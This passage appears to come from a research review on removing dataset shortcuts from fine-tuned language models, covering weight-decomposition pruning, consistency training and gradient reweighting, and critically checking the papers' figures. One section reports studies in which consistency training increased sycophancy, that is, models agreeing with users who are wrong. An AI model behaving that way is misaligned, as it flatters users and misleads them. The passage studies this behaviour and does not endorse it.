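### Removing the smallest parts instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, use the same decomposition but make almost the opposite assumption. They fine-tune all of a model's weights, subtract the original weights, and keep only the largest components of the difference:

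ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here σ_i is the size of component *i*. If a matrix has 1,000 components and the developer keeps 10%, the 100 largest remain. The method needs no further training. It assumes that fine-tuning stores broad patterns of the task in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

They tested three models with up to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between examples that follow a shortcut and examples that break it. Keeping 5–20% of the components reduced the gap by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract claims up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but the largest reduction, 68%, is only about threefold.

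The accuracy figures come from test sets that balance the two groups, where a shortcut does not help, so they don't show how much accuracy the method would lose on ordinary test data. Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, but they report each model's results at the share of components that reduced the gap most. Calculating that gap requires group labels, as with Just Train Twice.

Keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked less well, so it matters which components are kept. But the researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its original weights. To show this, they built an extreme case in which a marker appeared before every negative film review in the training data and before no positive one. On balanced test data, the original model was about 88% accurate and the fine-tuned one 51%. Keeping only 5% of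 the update brought accuracy back to 87%, mostly by undoing the fine-tuning.

The two papers don't settle whether shortcuts sit in the largest component or in the small ones, because they study different kinds of shortcut and use different training methods. Every insecure-code example has a malicious tone, while only some comments contain an identity term. Sun and Troitskii also found that LoRA updates lacked the structure their method uses. A developer who doesn't know what kind of bias to expect therefore can't assume that either method will remove the right part. The sizes of the components don't show which part to remove either, because in Sun and Troitskii's experiments they looked nearly the same for all the datasets, including the one with the marker.

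### Can training without a named bias entrench one?

Consistency training encourages a model to give matching answers, for example across several samples or differently worded prompts. It usually needs no human labels, because the model's own answers serve as training targets. If the model already relies on a shortcut, those answers may reflect it.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models with planted faults, including a shortcut in restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned models on 2,019 reviews, using only positive reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambience and negative reviews that didn't. They then had the models label held-out reviews and trained them on those labels. Finally, they tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, which a model following the shortcut would get wrong.

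Five of the methods generate labels. For example, one samples three answers and keeps the most probable, and another asks the model to revise its own draft. With these five methods, reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance. Two other methods train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a biasing cue. The one that matches internal activations increased reliance by 9.5 points on average, and the one that matches outputs reduced it by 13.2 points, but neither result was significant over 20 runs. The results on restaurant reviews therefore give no good evidence that consistency training entrenches or removes a shortcut.

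The evidence for entrenchment comes from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on about 20 arithmetic conversations in which the user always proposed the right answer. Sycophancy fits the definition of a dataset bias here, because agreeing with the user always gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, though Africa and Mani treat it as a separate fault. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. Revising drafts increased it by 7.8 points on average, while training on a single unselected answer reduced it by only 0.7 points.

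Selection can have this effect when the shortcut makes a model confident. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a shortcut, and those answers always get the highest probability. If the method samples three answers and keeps the most probable, it will choose a shortcut answer 87.5% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the three follows the shortcut. Africa and Mani found only a weak relation between an answer's score and its faults in most cases, so selection can't explain all their results.

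The effect of consistency training also depends on the starting model. For Llama 3.1, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' own answers, which were mostly sound in the earlier work and often sycophantic in theirs. Training with an objective that doesn't target a specific bias can therefore strengthen whichever tendency the model already has.

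### What carries over from classifiers

Debiasing large language models still requires some knowledge of the bias. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce the weight of training examples whose gradients point in a different direction from the gradient on validation data. This works only if the validation data follows the true rule. In their experiments, all of it did, while 70% of the training data followed a shortcut. Collecting such validation data for a real task requires knowing what the shortcut is. They tested the method on artificial tasks with a model of 3.2 million parameters, smaller than TinyBERT.

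One step of the method may even be harmful. If a gradient agrees only slightly with the validation gradient, this step can remove the part on which they agree, which would have helped.

Free-form answers are harder to handle because they have no single correct label. Reweighting, the product of experts and AFLite all depend on whether a simple model can predict an example's label, but a request for advice could have thousands of good replies. Preference data provides a label by recording which of two answers is better. Sun and colleagues had to leave the open-ended conversations in their training data unchanged because their method for finding biased features could not process examples without a label. GRASP avoids the problem during training by working on the weights, but its evaluation still relies on another language model to judge the answers.

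Pretraining data is also hard to filter, because a sentence that teaches a shortcut for one task may teach a useful fact for another. A developer can remove an easy SNLI pair because SNLI serves only one task. Even if a developer cleans the fine-tuning data perfectly, the model may already have learned the shortcut during pretraining.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied such correlations using 20,000 invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined facts such as their birthplace; otherwise those facts were random. As ρ rose, models gave more confident wrong answers about people they had never seen, and methods for detecting invented facts became less reliable. Training the models to say "I don't know" also worked less well. Increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not help.

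The researchers then tested real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on factual questions. As a rough measure of association, they used the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the things in a question and those that mention the things in the model's answer. Wang and colleagues report that models were more confident and gave the same answer more often when the overlap was high, even when the answer was wrong. However, things that often appear together are often truly related, so the same association that misleads a model on one question will help it on many others, and no single task's labels can separate the misleading cases from the helpful ones.
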